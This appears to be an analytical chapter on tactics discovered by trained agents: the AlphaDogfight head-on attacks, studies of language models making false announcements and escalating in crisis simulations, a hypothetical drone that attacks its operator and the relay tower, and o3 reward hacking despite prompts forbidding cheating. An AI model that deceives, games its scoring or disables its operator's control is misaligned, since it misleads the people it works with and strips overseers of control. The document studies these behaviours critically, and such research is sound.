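In August 2020 a program trained by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). It won mainly by flying straight at him and firing, a tactic that American training rules bar when pilots practise against each other. This contest is more relevant to weapons than hide-and-seek or Stratego because DARPA organized it and the program flew a detailed model of the F-16, a fighter in active service.

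The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, led into a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which is meant to automate air-to-air combat and build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams took part, ranging from major arms manufacturers to a firm of four people. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), they had less than a year to develop their agents.

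### The simulator and its gun

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of flight. Fights ran much faster than real time, so an agent could learn from many of them (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). APL also supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level, and the best had learned by self-play.

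Agents worked the F-16's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Their only weapon was a gun, and the simulator did not model its bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rule it used instead. An aircraft lost health whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from the opponent's nose. The damage per second was

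D = (3000 − d) / 2500,

where d is the distance in feet. A second in the cone cost an aircraft five times as much health at 500 feet as at 2,500. Closer than 500 feet, the gun did nothing.

The formula does not include direction, so a shot at the opponent's nose counted as much as a shot at its tail. A fight ended when one aircraft ran out of health, when one dropped below 1,000 feet and lost, or after 300 seconds, in a draw. Pope and colleagues do not list collision as an ending.

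### What Lockheed Martin's agent was rewarded for

Heron does not appear to have published its agent's reward terms, but Lockheed Martin's second-placed team published its own. The team's agent had three flying policies, and a fourth policy chose among them ten times a second. An untrained agent could learn almost nothing from the contest's own score, because random manoeuvres hardly ever put an opponent inside such a narrow cone. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps that experts consider useful, a technique called reward shaping.

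| What the reward covered | Control Zone policy | Two "shooter" policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the opponent | Rewarded, most of all from directly behind | Rewarded equally from any direction |
| Closing in from behind | Rewarded | Not covered |
| Having the opponent in the gun's cone | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Being in the opponent's cone | Penalized | Penalized |
| Flying too low | Penalized | Penalized |
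| Getting too close during a chase | Penalized | Not covered |

The usual aim in a dogfight is to get behind the opponent, but only the Control Zone policy received a reward for doing so. The designers left the direction of approach out of the shooter policies' reward, and in training these policies learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". Nobody programmed a head-on attack or offered a special reward for it.

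The penalty for getting too close was meant to stop the aircraft from overshooting a target it was chasing, although it looks like a safety rule. In the published formula, the penalty nearly disappears when two aircraft meet nose to nose.

### Five losses for the human pilot

Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other programs over the three days. The agent then fought five times, from neutral starting positions, against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

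Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks, but he lost all five fights without firing a shot. DeMay and colleagues report that he survived the early passes only in the fifth, by manoeuvring sharply up and down as well as sideways. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, with shots from head on and from the side, so the result was not peculiar to Heron's program.

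Both agents had information that no pilot has in combat. The simulator gave them the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health fifty times a second, without sensor error. In Aviation Today (2020), an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman" but warned that such perfect information never occurs in real combat. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the trials' unrealistic features.

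The organizers tried to make the contest more even. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed the range, closing speed and angle to his opponent, and an icon pointed to the other aircraft whenever it was out of view. But he had to notice these figures, interpret them and move a joystick, while the agent received them as numbers. The gun's cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet, but only about 17 feet across at 500 feet. Holding a target inside it during a head-on pass requires fast, exact corrections, which programs make well. The dispute over AlphaStar's precision in battle raised a similar issue.

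Five fights with one pilot establish that the agent was very good at this game, but not how much of its margin came from tactics and how much from aim. Dan Javorsek, who also managed Gamebreaker for DARPA, restricted his own claim to "this limited environment".

### Why it paid to fly head-on

The damage formula explains most of the tactic. Suppose each aircraft starts with a health of 1, and the two fly at each other with a combined speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots each. They cross the gun's whole range, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in two seconds, during which an agent makes 100 control decisions. The damage rate rises from 0 to 1 per second over that distance, averaging 0.5, so an agent that keeps its aim throughout destroys its opponent in a single pass.

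If one of them stops firing and turns away at 800 feet, it has inflicted about 0.77 damage by then. The other agent keeps firing for another quarter of a second, inflicts the remaining 0.23 and wins with 0.23 of its own health left.

Something similar happened in the final, where Pope and colleagues write that their agent was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange, leaving Heron's agent with little health. Their agent fired 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, and it seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange. When it survived the first pass, it could generally gain the better position and keep it.

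The Lockheed Martin team blames its training, which multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to give the shooter policies more practice at firing. This made a single pass less decisive than it was in the contest. The published reward formulas suggest another cause. The shaped reward for a shot fell steeply below about 1,000 feet. At 800 feet it was about 2% of its full value, although the simulator's damage rate there was 88% of its maximum. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed near full strength. Those rewards would encourage an agent to turn away just when Heron's agent was doing the most damage.

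DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour its designers did not intend. In Lockheed Martin's case, it made the agent cautious. How readily an agent flies at another aircraft can evidently depend on a few formula constants that the team chose for other reasons.

### A safety rule that the simulator left out

The winning agent would veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots train under rules that prohibit such close passes. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a guide for student pilots, sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with the gun and adds that "head-on guns are prohibited". It also requires a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft at all times.

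Banger flew for the Air Force, which sets out its rules for air-to-air training in *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (U.S. Air Force, 2020). A supplement for its Pacific units (U.S. Air Force, 1998) refers to a minimum attack range of 500 feet. The Center for Public Integrity gives the normal limits as 500 feet and no direct face-offs. It explains that these limits are also useful in combat, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

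These are safety rules for training, not laws of war. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* calls the 500-foot bubble a "safety rule" for training and cautions that in real combat a pilot has to consider the adversary's weapons. An enemy fighter is a lawful target from any direction. A pilot who attacks head-on does not feign protected status or use anyone as a shield, and the attack is not deceptive, because it works on an opponent who knows it is coming.

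Nothing indicates that Heron's agent ever received the rule. The simulator did not enforce it, the score did not penalize breaking it, and the agent routinely broke it. Heron may have penalized closeness in its own training, but if so, the penalty was too weak to prevent this. The agent therefore played a game that lacked a restriction on human pilots, rather than defying one it had been given. Ataraxos similarly learned Stratego without the etiquette of its human players.

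The simulator did enforce one other limit, a floor at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that crossed it lost the fight. Early in the trials, agents often flew into the ground. In 300 evaluation fights against three other programs, Lockheed Martin's final agent never lost by flying too low, while eight of its 191 wins came from opponents who did. The agents' behaviour reflected the penalty for crossing the floor and the absence of one for flying within 100 feet of another aircraft.

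Lockheed Martin's agent was penalized for entering the opponent's line of fire, and every agent lost the fight if it ran out of health, but the scoring left out the danger of colliding or of hitting debris. The Center for Public Integrity is therefore only half right to attribute the head-on attacks to the lack of a self-preservation instinct.

Adding collisions to the simulator would correct the physics but would not make agents follow the 500-foot rule. If both sides lost the fight when they collided, an agent with perfect information might learn to pass at 150 feet instead of 100, still well under the limit. The limit leaves room for human error and for pilots who lose sight of each other, and an agent that does neither in its simulator gains nothing from that margin.

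### From the simulator to the X-62A

After the trials, DARPA made the simulated fights more complex and then moved to real aircraft. By 2021, according to The War Zone, ACE was simulating fights of two aircraft against one, with a notional missile as well as the gun, and planned to continue in L-39 jet trainers. The full-scale dogfights were flown in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental software in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Lockheed Martin, the former AlphaDogfight entrant EpiSci, and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, among the industry partners.

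In September 2023 learned agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. DARPA and the Air Force announced this in April 2024 but did not disclose who won. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agents off but reportedly never had to during the dogfights.

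Two thousand feet is 20 times the distance that Heron's agent sometimes left in the simulator. That alone does not show that the agents had learned restraint, because a safe distance can come from several places:

- The reward can include a penalty for getting close.
- A filter can block or correct commands that would bring the aircraft too near each other.
- The test plan can start each fight from positions that make a near miss unlikely.
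- A safety pilot can take over.

A penalty discourages a behaviour but does not rule it out. Suppose passing very close raises an agent's chance of winning by ten percentage points and causes a collision once in a hundred passes. Training will favour the close pass unless the penalty for a collision is larger than the reward for ten wins. A filter works like the action mask in Stratego, so a clean flight record with a filter in place is weak evidence about the policy. To give the agent credit for keeping its distance, an evaluator would need a log of how often the filter or the safety pilot intervened.

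On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the AI-piloted F-16, after tests that began in April, according to Johns Hopkins APL. His flight is good evidence that officials were confident in the aircraft and its safeguards, but it provides no evidence of what the agents would do without those safeguards.

Moving a learned policy to new hardware can also change its behaviour. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs on different types of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team truncated the numbers the policies received and produced to deal with this. An agent that passes a safety test on one computer may therefore need retesting on the computer that will fly the aircraft.

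European companies have flown similar trials. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E fighter in three test flights, the last against another real Gripen. A pilot was aboard as a safeguard. The engagements were beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with sensors and missiles. An enemy has to infer much more from incomplete signals there than in a gunfight, which leaves more room for deception.

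### Decoys and bait

No published study seems to have measured a decoy or lure discovered by a learned air-combat agent. Such a tactic would be the closest known parallel to the feints in StarCraft II and Generals.io.

The design of the AlphaDogfight Trials made deception unlikely. Each agent always knew its opponent's exact position and speed, so it could be wrong only about what the opponent would do next. An agent could still have drawn its opponent into a turn by starting one itself, but a single accurate pass could decide a fight, so an elaborate lure would have gained it little.

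One of APL's practice opponents did use a trick of this kind. It could slow down abruptly when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy flew past. A programmer wrote that response, so its use is not evidence that an AI would learn it through training.

Team fights offer more opportunities, because one aircraft can present itself as a target while another attacks. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams that mixed two types of aircraft. Each aircraft had one policy for fighting and one for escaping, and a "commander" policy chose between them. An aircraft ordered to escape could draw pursuers towards its teammates, and the commander could learn to order escapes for that purpose. But both sides again had perfect information, and the aircraft moved in only two dimensions.

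The test described for Generals.io could also identify bait in such a system. The exposed aircraft is bait if it draws fire only because the opponent misjudges the danger behind it.

Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, has already suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could absorb enemy ammunition to protect human pilots. Using an uncrewed aircraft as a decoy would normally be a lawful ruse, and an army can order the tactic without an AI agent having to discover it first.

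In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment write that tactics development may benefit from agents that explore new strategies "with few restrictions". This is a sensible way to find ideas for people to review. But if the simulator made both lawful and unlawful tactics possible, the search would produce both, and someone would have to tell them apart before a pilot or a program used them.

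### The drone that "killed its operator"

The events in the most famous story about a military AI finding a forbidden way to win did not happen. On 1 June 2023 the *Guardian* reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences. In his account, the drone attacked its operator because the operator sometimes vetoed strikes. When told not to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands.

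An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said (Wood, 2023, *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*), adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained system has done, though writers list it beside cases that researchers observed.

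The thought experiment can still be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a drone earns one point for each of ten radar sites it destroys, and its operator vetoes three of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it earns 7 points. If it can kill the operator and then strike all ten sites, it earns 10. A 2-point penalty for killing the operator would leave it with 8, which is too many to deter it. A 4-point penalty would leave it with 6 and deter it, but the drone could still earn 10 by destroying the tower instead if the designers had attached no penalty to that.

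This reasoning depends on the unstated assumption that the drone may fire when it receives no message from the operator. If it needed the operator's approval for every strike and could not forge it, killing the operator or cutting the link would reduce its score to 0. Hamilton's outcome is plausible if the drone may fire unless the operator vetoes the strike, but much less plausible if it must wait for permission.

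The hiders' two ways of trapping the seekers are a real counterpart to the second half of the story, in which a ban on one method leads to another.

Wood objects to treating such a result as a reason to abandon a weapon, because tests are meant to find unwanted behaviour. He also argues that developers who expect a public outcry over every failure will be tempted to hide their failures. He is right about the incentive, but a simulated test can reveal an attack on the operator only if the simulation includes an operator the drone can attack.

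## Language models that deceive in simulated crises and conflict games

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and companies usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It can play a game it has never practised when a researcher describes the rules in a written prompt. The model replies with a move, and its learned parameters don't change during the game.

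Its tactics therefore have a different origin from those of Ataraxos or the dogfighting agents. Human writing contains many bluffs, false promises and ambushes, so a language model can produce such tactics on the first turn, before any reward in the game has favoured them. The raider at the two gates could never discover the white flag, but a language model can describe a false surrender in detail without having tried one. CICERO also included a language model, but a separate planner chose its moves, whereas in the studies below a single model both writes the messages and chooses the actions.

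Researchers can also state a rule in a language model's prompt. The model can still make the forbidden move, which an action mask would prevent, so an experiment can test whether it obeys. However, the wording of the prompt can itself bring out the behaviour under study.

### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about resources and war played by 20 copies of OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini. Each agent builds industry and military forces, which wear down a shared environment, and can attack one neighbour per turn. An attacker with more forces than its target wins and seizes some of the target's industry. A game lasts up to 40 turns.

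In most versions, each agent also tells its neighbours whether it will attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did.

| Category | What the agent declared | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | Did not attack |
| Honest threat | An attack on A | Attacked A |
| Bluff | An attack on A | Did not attack |
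| Diversion | An attack on A | Attacked B |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked A |

The last three categories count as lies. They made up 44% of declarations when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they had it.

In the runs with permission, the prompt included a section saying that the agents were allowed to lie. In the "no permission" runs, the researchers left that section out. They describe no rule against lying and no instruction to be honest, and they do not print the prompts. The 44% is therefore the rate for agents that were neither permitted nor forbidden to lie. A third set of runs with an explicit ban would have been more informative about weapons, since the law of war forbids some deceptions.

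Permission raised the share of false declarations by 21 percentage points. Diversion doubled from 17% to 34%, which accounts for 17 of those points, while bluffing rose modestly and backstabbing hardly changed. The researchers do not test why, but attacks rose by only about a tenth, from 312–321 per game to about 345, so many of the extra diversions probably replaced honest threats. Agents would then have attacked much as before but no longer named the real victim.

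The rules give agents a reason to lie about whom they will attack. An attack succeeds only against a weaker neighbour, and an agent that names its real target gives that target time to build more forces. Naming someone else or promising peace would avoid this, but an agent that promises peace stops looking dangerous to its other neighbours. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation or patterns in the training text may keep backstabbing rare. When agents were shown how truthful each neighbour had been, they backstabbed even less but lied about as often overall, which fits the retaliation explanation.

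Some of these "lies" may be changes of plan. Suppose an agent with 8 units of force declares an attack on a neighbour with 5, and the neighbour builds up to 9 in response. The attack can no longer win, so the agent calls it off or picks a weaker target. The study counts calling it off as a bluff and switching targets as a diversion, because it records no private plan to compare with the declaration. Replanning alone cannot easily explain why a few words of permission doubled the diversions, but it could account for much of the 44%.

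Backstabbing, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, matters most for the law of war because it resembles a false truce. It made up about 0.4% to 2% of declarations, depending on the condition. The share of peace promises that agents broke is a more useful figure, and it could be much higher. If only 10% of declarations promised peace and 1% were backstabs, agents would have broken one in ten of those promises.

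The study also does not measure whether a false declaration helped the agent that made it, so it shows that what these agents said often differed from what they did, but not that they misled anyone to their own advantage.

### A private plan before the announcement

CICERO's transcripts could not settle whether its broken promises were false from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, designed an experiment that records each agent's plan before it speaks. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had three stages:

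1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it planned to take and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents announced their intended actions publicly, one after another.
3. Having read all the announcements, each agent privately chose its real action.

Suppose an agent announces that it will order a cheap meal and then orders an expensive one. It may have already planned to order the expensive meal, in which case the announcement was false when the agent made it, or it may have planned to order the cheap one and changed course after hearing the others. A transcript of announcements and actions would look identical in both cases.

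The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.6 on six standard games from economics. In groups made up of one model, how often the model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally, but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Llama ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and Claude from 0% to 61.9%. Shi and colleagues summarize this as a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but in their own figures the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Llama's range of 88 percentage points still shows that a model's honesty in one game is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

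Most broken announcements were false from the start, judging by the models' written plans. The share exceeded 96% for both GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and in the El Farol Bar game, where going out is fun only if fewer than half the players go. The same method gave the opposite result for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in that game, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time.

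The published formula for this share can miscount in games where agents choose a number. If an agent plans to contribute 2 tokens, announces 5 and then contributes 0, the formula counts that as premeditated. Under the paper's written description, this should not count, because the plan did not predict the action. The figures above 96% are unaffected because they come from games with only two actions.

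A more basic concern is that the model wrote the plan on request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice, and they call the result *self-reported* premeditation. The procedure may also encourage what it measures. They ask each agent separately what it will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two can differ. They then show the agent its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice, so an agent that merely stays consistent with its notes will seem to have premeditated its choice. Running the same games without the planning stage would show how much the procedure contributes.

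Even so, when an action contradicts the announcement but follows a plan written beforehand, the design rules out a change of mind after the announcement, which transcripts leave open as an explanation. Such a plan is therefore better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, such as CICERO's excuse to Russia.

### When a broken announcement misleads nobody

Many of the broken announcements in these games do not count as deception in the behavioural sense. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player does best by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, but everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and only 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents promised the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one for ten rounds. They rated their trust in each other between 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they seem not to have believed the promises. They also gained nothing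 from breaking them, since each earned exactly 2.

Llama agents broke their announcements even more often in the same game, 98.4% of the time, but in the other direction. They announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned an average of 2.99. Judged only by broken announcements, these cooperative agents would rank as slightly more deceptive than the GPT-5.2 agents.

Claude's behavior in the Diner's Dilemma suggests that a model can start a game with a tactic and then mostly abandon it. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, before they had seen any results, then 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. No training took place between rounds, so the change must have come from the information about the previous round in their prompts.

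Groups that mixed models provide better evidence that announcements can mislead. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama ordered the cheap meal because it treated the others' promises as commitments, while the others ignored its announcements. But Llama also ordered the cheap meal when playing with copies of itself that announced the expensive one, so it may have cooperated regardless of what the others said and earned less without being deceived. Giving Llama true and false announcements in otherwise identical rounds would distinguish the two explanations.

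### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied the same question in a setting much closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The options ranged from complete surrender, through conventional attacks, to all-out nuclear war. The simulation gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

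On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%.

Payne's most striking claim is that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its action matched its signal 84% of the time when the action scored below 200. The action was more aggressive than the signal 70% of the time when it scored between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Sorting turns by the severity of the action exaggerates this contrast. Most possible signals are milder than an action near the top of the scale, so even a model that chose its signals at random would seem to exceed them more often at high levels. Sorting by the severity of the signal would be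 a fairer test.

The quotation that Payne presents as Claude acknowledging the strategy is also weak evidence. In it, Claude explains why it is going further than it expects its opponent to go, as the simulation required whenever a model's action differed from its forecast. The quotation does not mention a gap between what Claude had signalled and what it did.

Payne's main example for GPT-5.2 has a different problem, which is that the model's last signal was truthful. On turn 18 of a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 bluffed by signalling a limited nuclear step (level 350) but taking only conventional action (level 80). On turn 19 it signalled a broader nuclear campaign (725), and the recorded action was all-out nuclear war (1,000). Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through, but he also explains that GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it signalled, and that the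 simulation's random accidents raised the action to 1,000. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so if the match rates use the actions that took effect rather than the ones the models chose, they overstate how often models exceeded their signals.

The earlier bluff may still have misled the opponent. On turn 19 Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to do what it said, and predicted a conventional attack. Payne's design records a forecast on every turn, whereas most of the game evidence includes no measure of what the other side expected. Comparing forecast errors after true signals with those after false ones would show whether false signals regularly misled opponents.

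GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed sharply between scenarios. Against the other models, it mostly signalled and showed restraint in the four games without a deadline, and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use every time and won six. The numbers are small, and the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. Still, anyone who had tested the model only in the open-ended scenarios would have badly misjudged how it would act in the others.

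None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne has published the full results, so a researcher could check whether any model announced a surrender or a concession and attacked on the same turn. That would be the closest thing in these studies to a false surrender, although the simulation has no law protecting a side that gives up.

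### An earlier study of escalation

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run two years before Payne's with earlier models. In each simulation, eight nations controlled by the same language model interacted for 14 turns. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in total. Nations could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and could send each other private messages.

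The study measured escalation rather than deception, scoring each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns in any scenario. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

These results are therefore not evidence that language models deceive in a crisis. A nation that openly builds up its forces and attacks has escalated without misleading anyone. The simulations could still be used to study deception, since each model wrote down its private reasoning before it acted and sent messages. A researcher could compare the reasoning, actions and messages, much as Shi and colleagues did.

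### Evasive answers in Among Us

Lies are harder to count when agents speak freely instead of announcing one action from a list. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) tried to count them in a text version of the party game Among Us. A few players are secretly impostors who kill the others and try to avoid detection, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to vote out. Copies of Meta's model Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games. Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements and agreed with human judges on 86% of a sample of 50.

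Of the statements counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. Evasive statements were more common in games where players voted out more people, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. However, each such vote follows a meeting, and more meetings give players more chances to speak.

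The result points to a gap in the other experiments, because comparing declared and actual targets would miss an agent that says "I have not ruled anything out" and then attacks. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector had the same limitation with CICERO.

### Are the models only playing a part?

A reader could accept all these measurements and still object that the models are acting. An actor who lies on stage has not deceived the audience, and a model cast as a ruthless leader may simply be writing what such a character would say.

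The objection fits some of this evidence well. Milkowski and Weninger assigned the role of impostor, which requires deception. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities, and one leader had a reputation for being unpredictable. He calls Gemini "The Madman" partly because it wrote about using its unpredictability as a tool. But when Claude played the unpredictable leader, it also wrote that its reputation would keep the opponent uncertain, so at least some of the "madman" behavior came from the prompt.

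Other results are harder to explain as acting. The prompts used by Shi and colleagues assign no personality. They address the model as an agent in a strategic game and tell it to maximize its outcome, yet false announcements were still common. It could be argued that "player in a strategic game" is also a role, and one in which people expect bluffing. Bhandary and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this explains everything. If the models had already assumed that lying was allowed in a game, telling them so should have changed little, but it raised the rate from 44% to 65%. But the models may have read the permission as a hint that lying was expected.

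Rivera and colleagues tried to keep the models from treating the scenario as an exercise by telling them that their actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated. But the nations were named after colours, so a model could have answered as it would in an obvious exercise. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions, while no other model exceeded about 0.2%. If the script alone determined the behaviour, models given nearly the same script should have acted more alike.

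The objection is also weaker than it seems, because people put language models to work by giving them roles. A military user would do the same, perhaps making the model an adviser to a commander or the controller of a group of drones. If the model then sends an enemy a false message because its role seems to call for it, the enemy is still misled. The objection does show that these studies measure how models respond to particular prompts, so their percentages cannot be used to estimate how often a model would lie in other settings.

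An agent's actions during a test can also affect systems outside it. The agents in these studies could only write messages and choose moves, but an agent with software tools and a network connection could harm real systems while trying only to score well in an evaluation.

Researchers could measure the effect of role-playing by keeping a game's rules and payoffs constant and changing only how they describe the game to the models. They would tell one group of models that they are characters in a story, a second that they are testing a decision aid, and a third that a real commander will act on their messages. If the third group made false announcements much less often, that would support the objection. If the rate stayed the same, the fictional setting would explain little, provided the models' written reasoning gave no sign that they had recognized the third version as a test.

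## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases on the five questions from the opening section. It leaves out the drone that "killed its operator", because nobody ran that simulation.

| Case | Did the tactic itself earn reward? | Did the rules allow it? | Where did it come from? | How well did anyone measure it? | Could the agent break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
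| Pluribus: bluffs | No, only chips | Yes | Self-play | Win rate, but no count of bluffs | No |
| DeepNash and Ataraxos: bluffs | No, though Ataraxos's training also favoured unpredictability | Yes | Self-play | Selected positions and players' impressions | No |
| AlphaStar: feints | No | Yes | Human games or self-play | A claim without a count | No |
| Generals.io agent: feints | No, only wins | Yes | Self-play, if it feints at all | No count | No |
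| CICERO: broken promises | No, only expected score | The game did, but its designers wanted honesty | A planner chose the attacks; a language model imitated human chat | Transcripts and an unreliable detector | Yes, the honesty norm |
| Hide-and-seek: exploits | No | Yes | Self-play | Three training runs that tracked objects but not surfing | Only limits that carried a penalty |
| Eurisko: odd fleets | No, only simulated victories | Yes | A search that Lenat guided | A fleet list and recollections | No |
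| AlphaDogfight: head-on attacks | Lockheed Martin rewarded shots from any direction; Heron's rewards are unpublished | The contest did, but pilots' training rules do not | Practice in a simulator | Five fights with a pilot and hundreds between programs | Only the altitude floor |
| Language models: false announcements | No training took place during the games | Yes, or the prompt left it open | Earlier training and the prompt | Thousands of announcements counted | No, since no prompt stated a ban |

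In nearly every row, a program made many attempts to raise a measurable score against an opponent or environment that responded to its actions, and it found tactics nobody had specified. The language models are the main exception, because they needed no practice in the game.

The number of attempts is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce outside a computer. At one game a minute, the 380 million games played before box surfing appeared would take more than 700 years. A battlefield optimizer would therefore have to find its tactics in a simulator or learn them from records of what people have done and written.

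### Which agents could break a rule

The last column matters most for the law of war. The bluffing and feinting agents could make only moves that the game's rules allowed, so their behavior supports the prediction that a battlefield optimizer would learn lawful ruses but is little evidence about perfidy.

The agents in the dogfights apparently never received the pilots' rule against head-on attacks, so the dogfights are not the exception they can seem to be. A military simulator could omit a legal restriction in the same way.

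Where breaking a rule did have consequences for the agents, their behaviour reflected those consequences. Lockheed Martin's agent learned to stay above the altitude floor, the hiders found a way to trap the seekers without going near the walls, and CICERO broke promises for small gains. So a rule can fail because the consequences of breaking it are too small, or because its wording allows behaviour it was meant to prevent.

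CICERO is the only game case in which an agent violated a norm that its designers had tried to instil. Still, the violation resembles a broken truce more than a feigned surrender, because a Diplomacy player trusts an ally at their own risk, while a soldier is legally required to hold fire at a white flag. No opponent in any of the games has that kind of duty.

### When the prompt forbids cheating

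Better evidence on stated prohibitions comes from tests of language models on office and programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports one such test. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a programming task in which it often planned to cheat the scoring system. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, a term that largely overlaps with specification gaming. METR then added different instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat.

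*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs each, the differences are too small to rank the instructions, but none of them came close to stopping the behaviour. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. The boat that circled for points had no comparable information about what its designers wanted.

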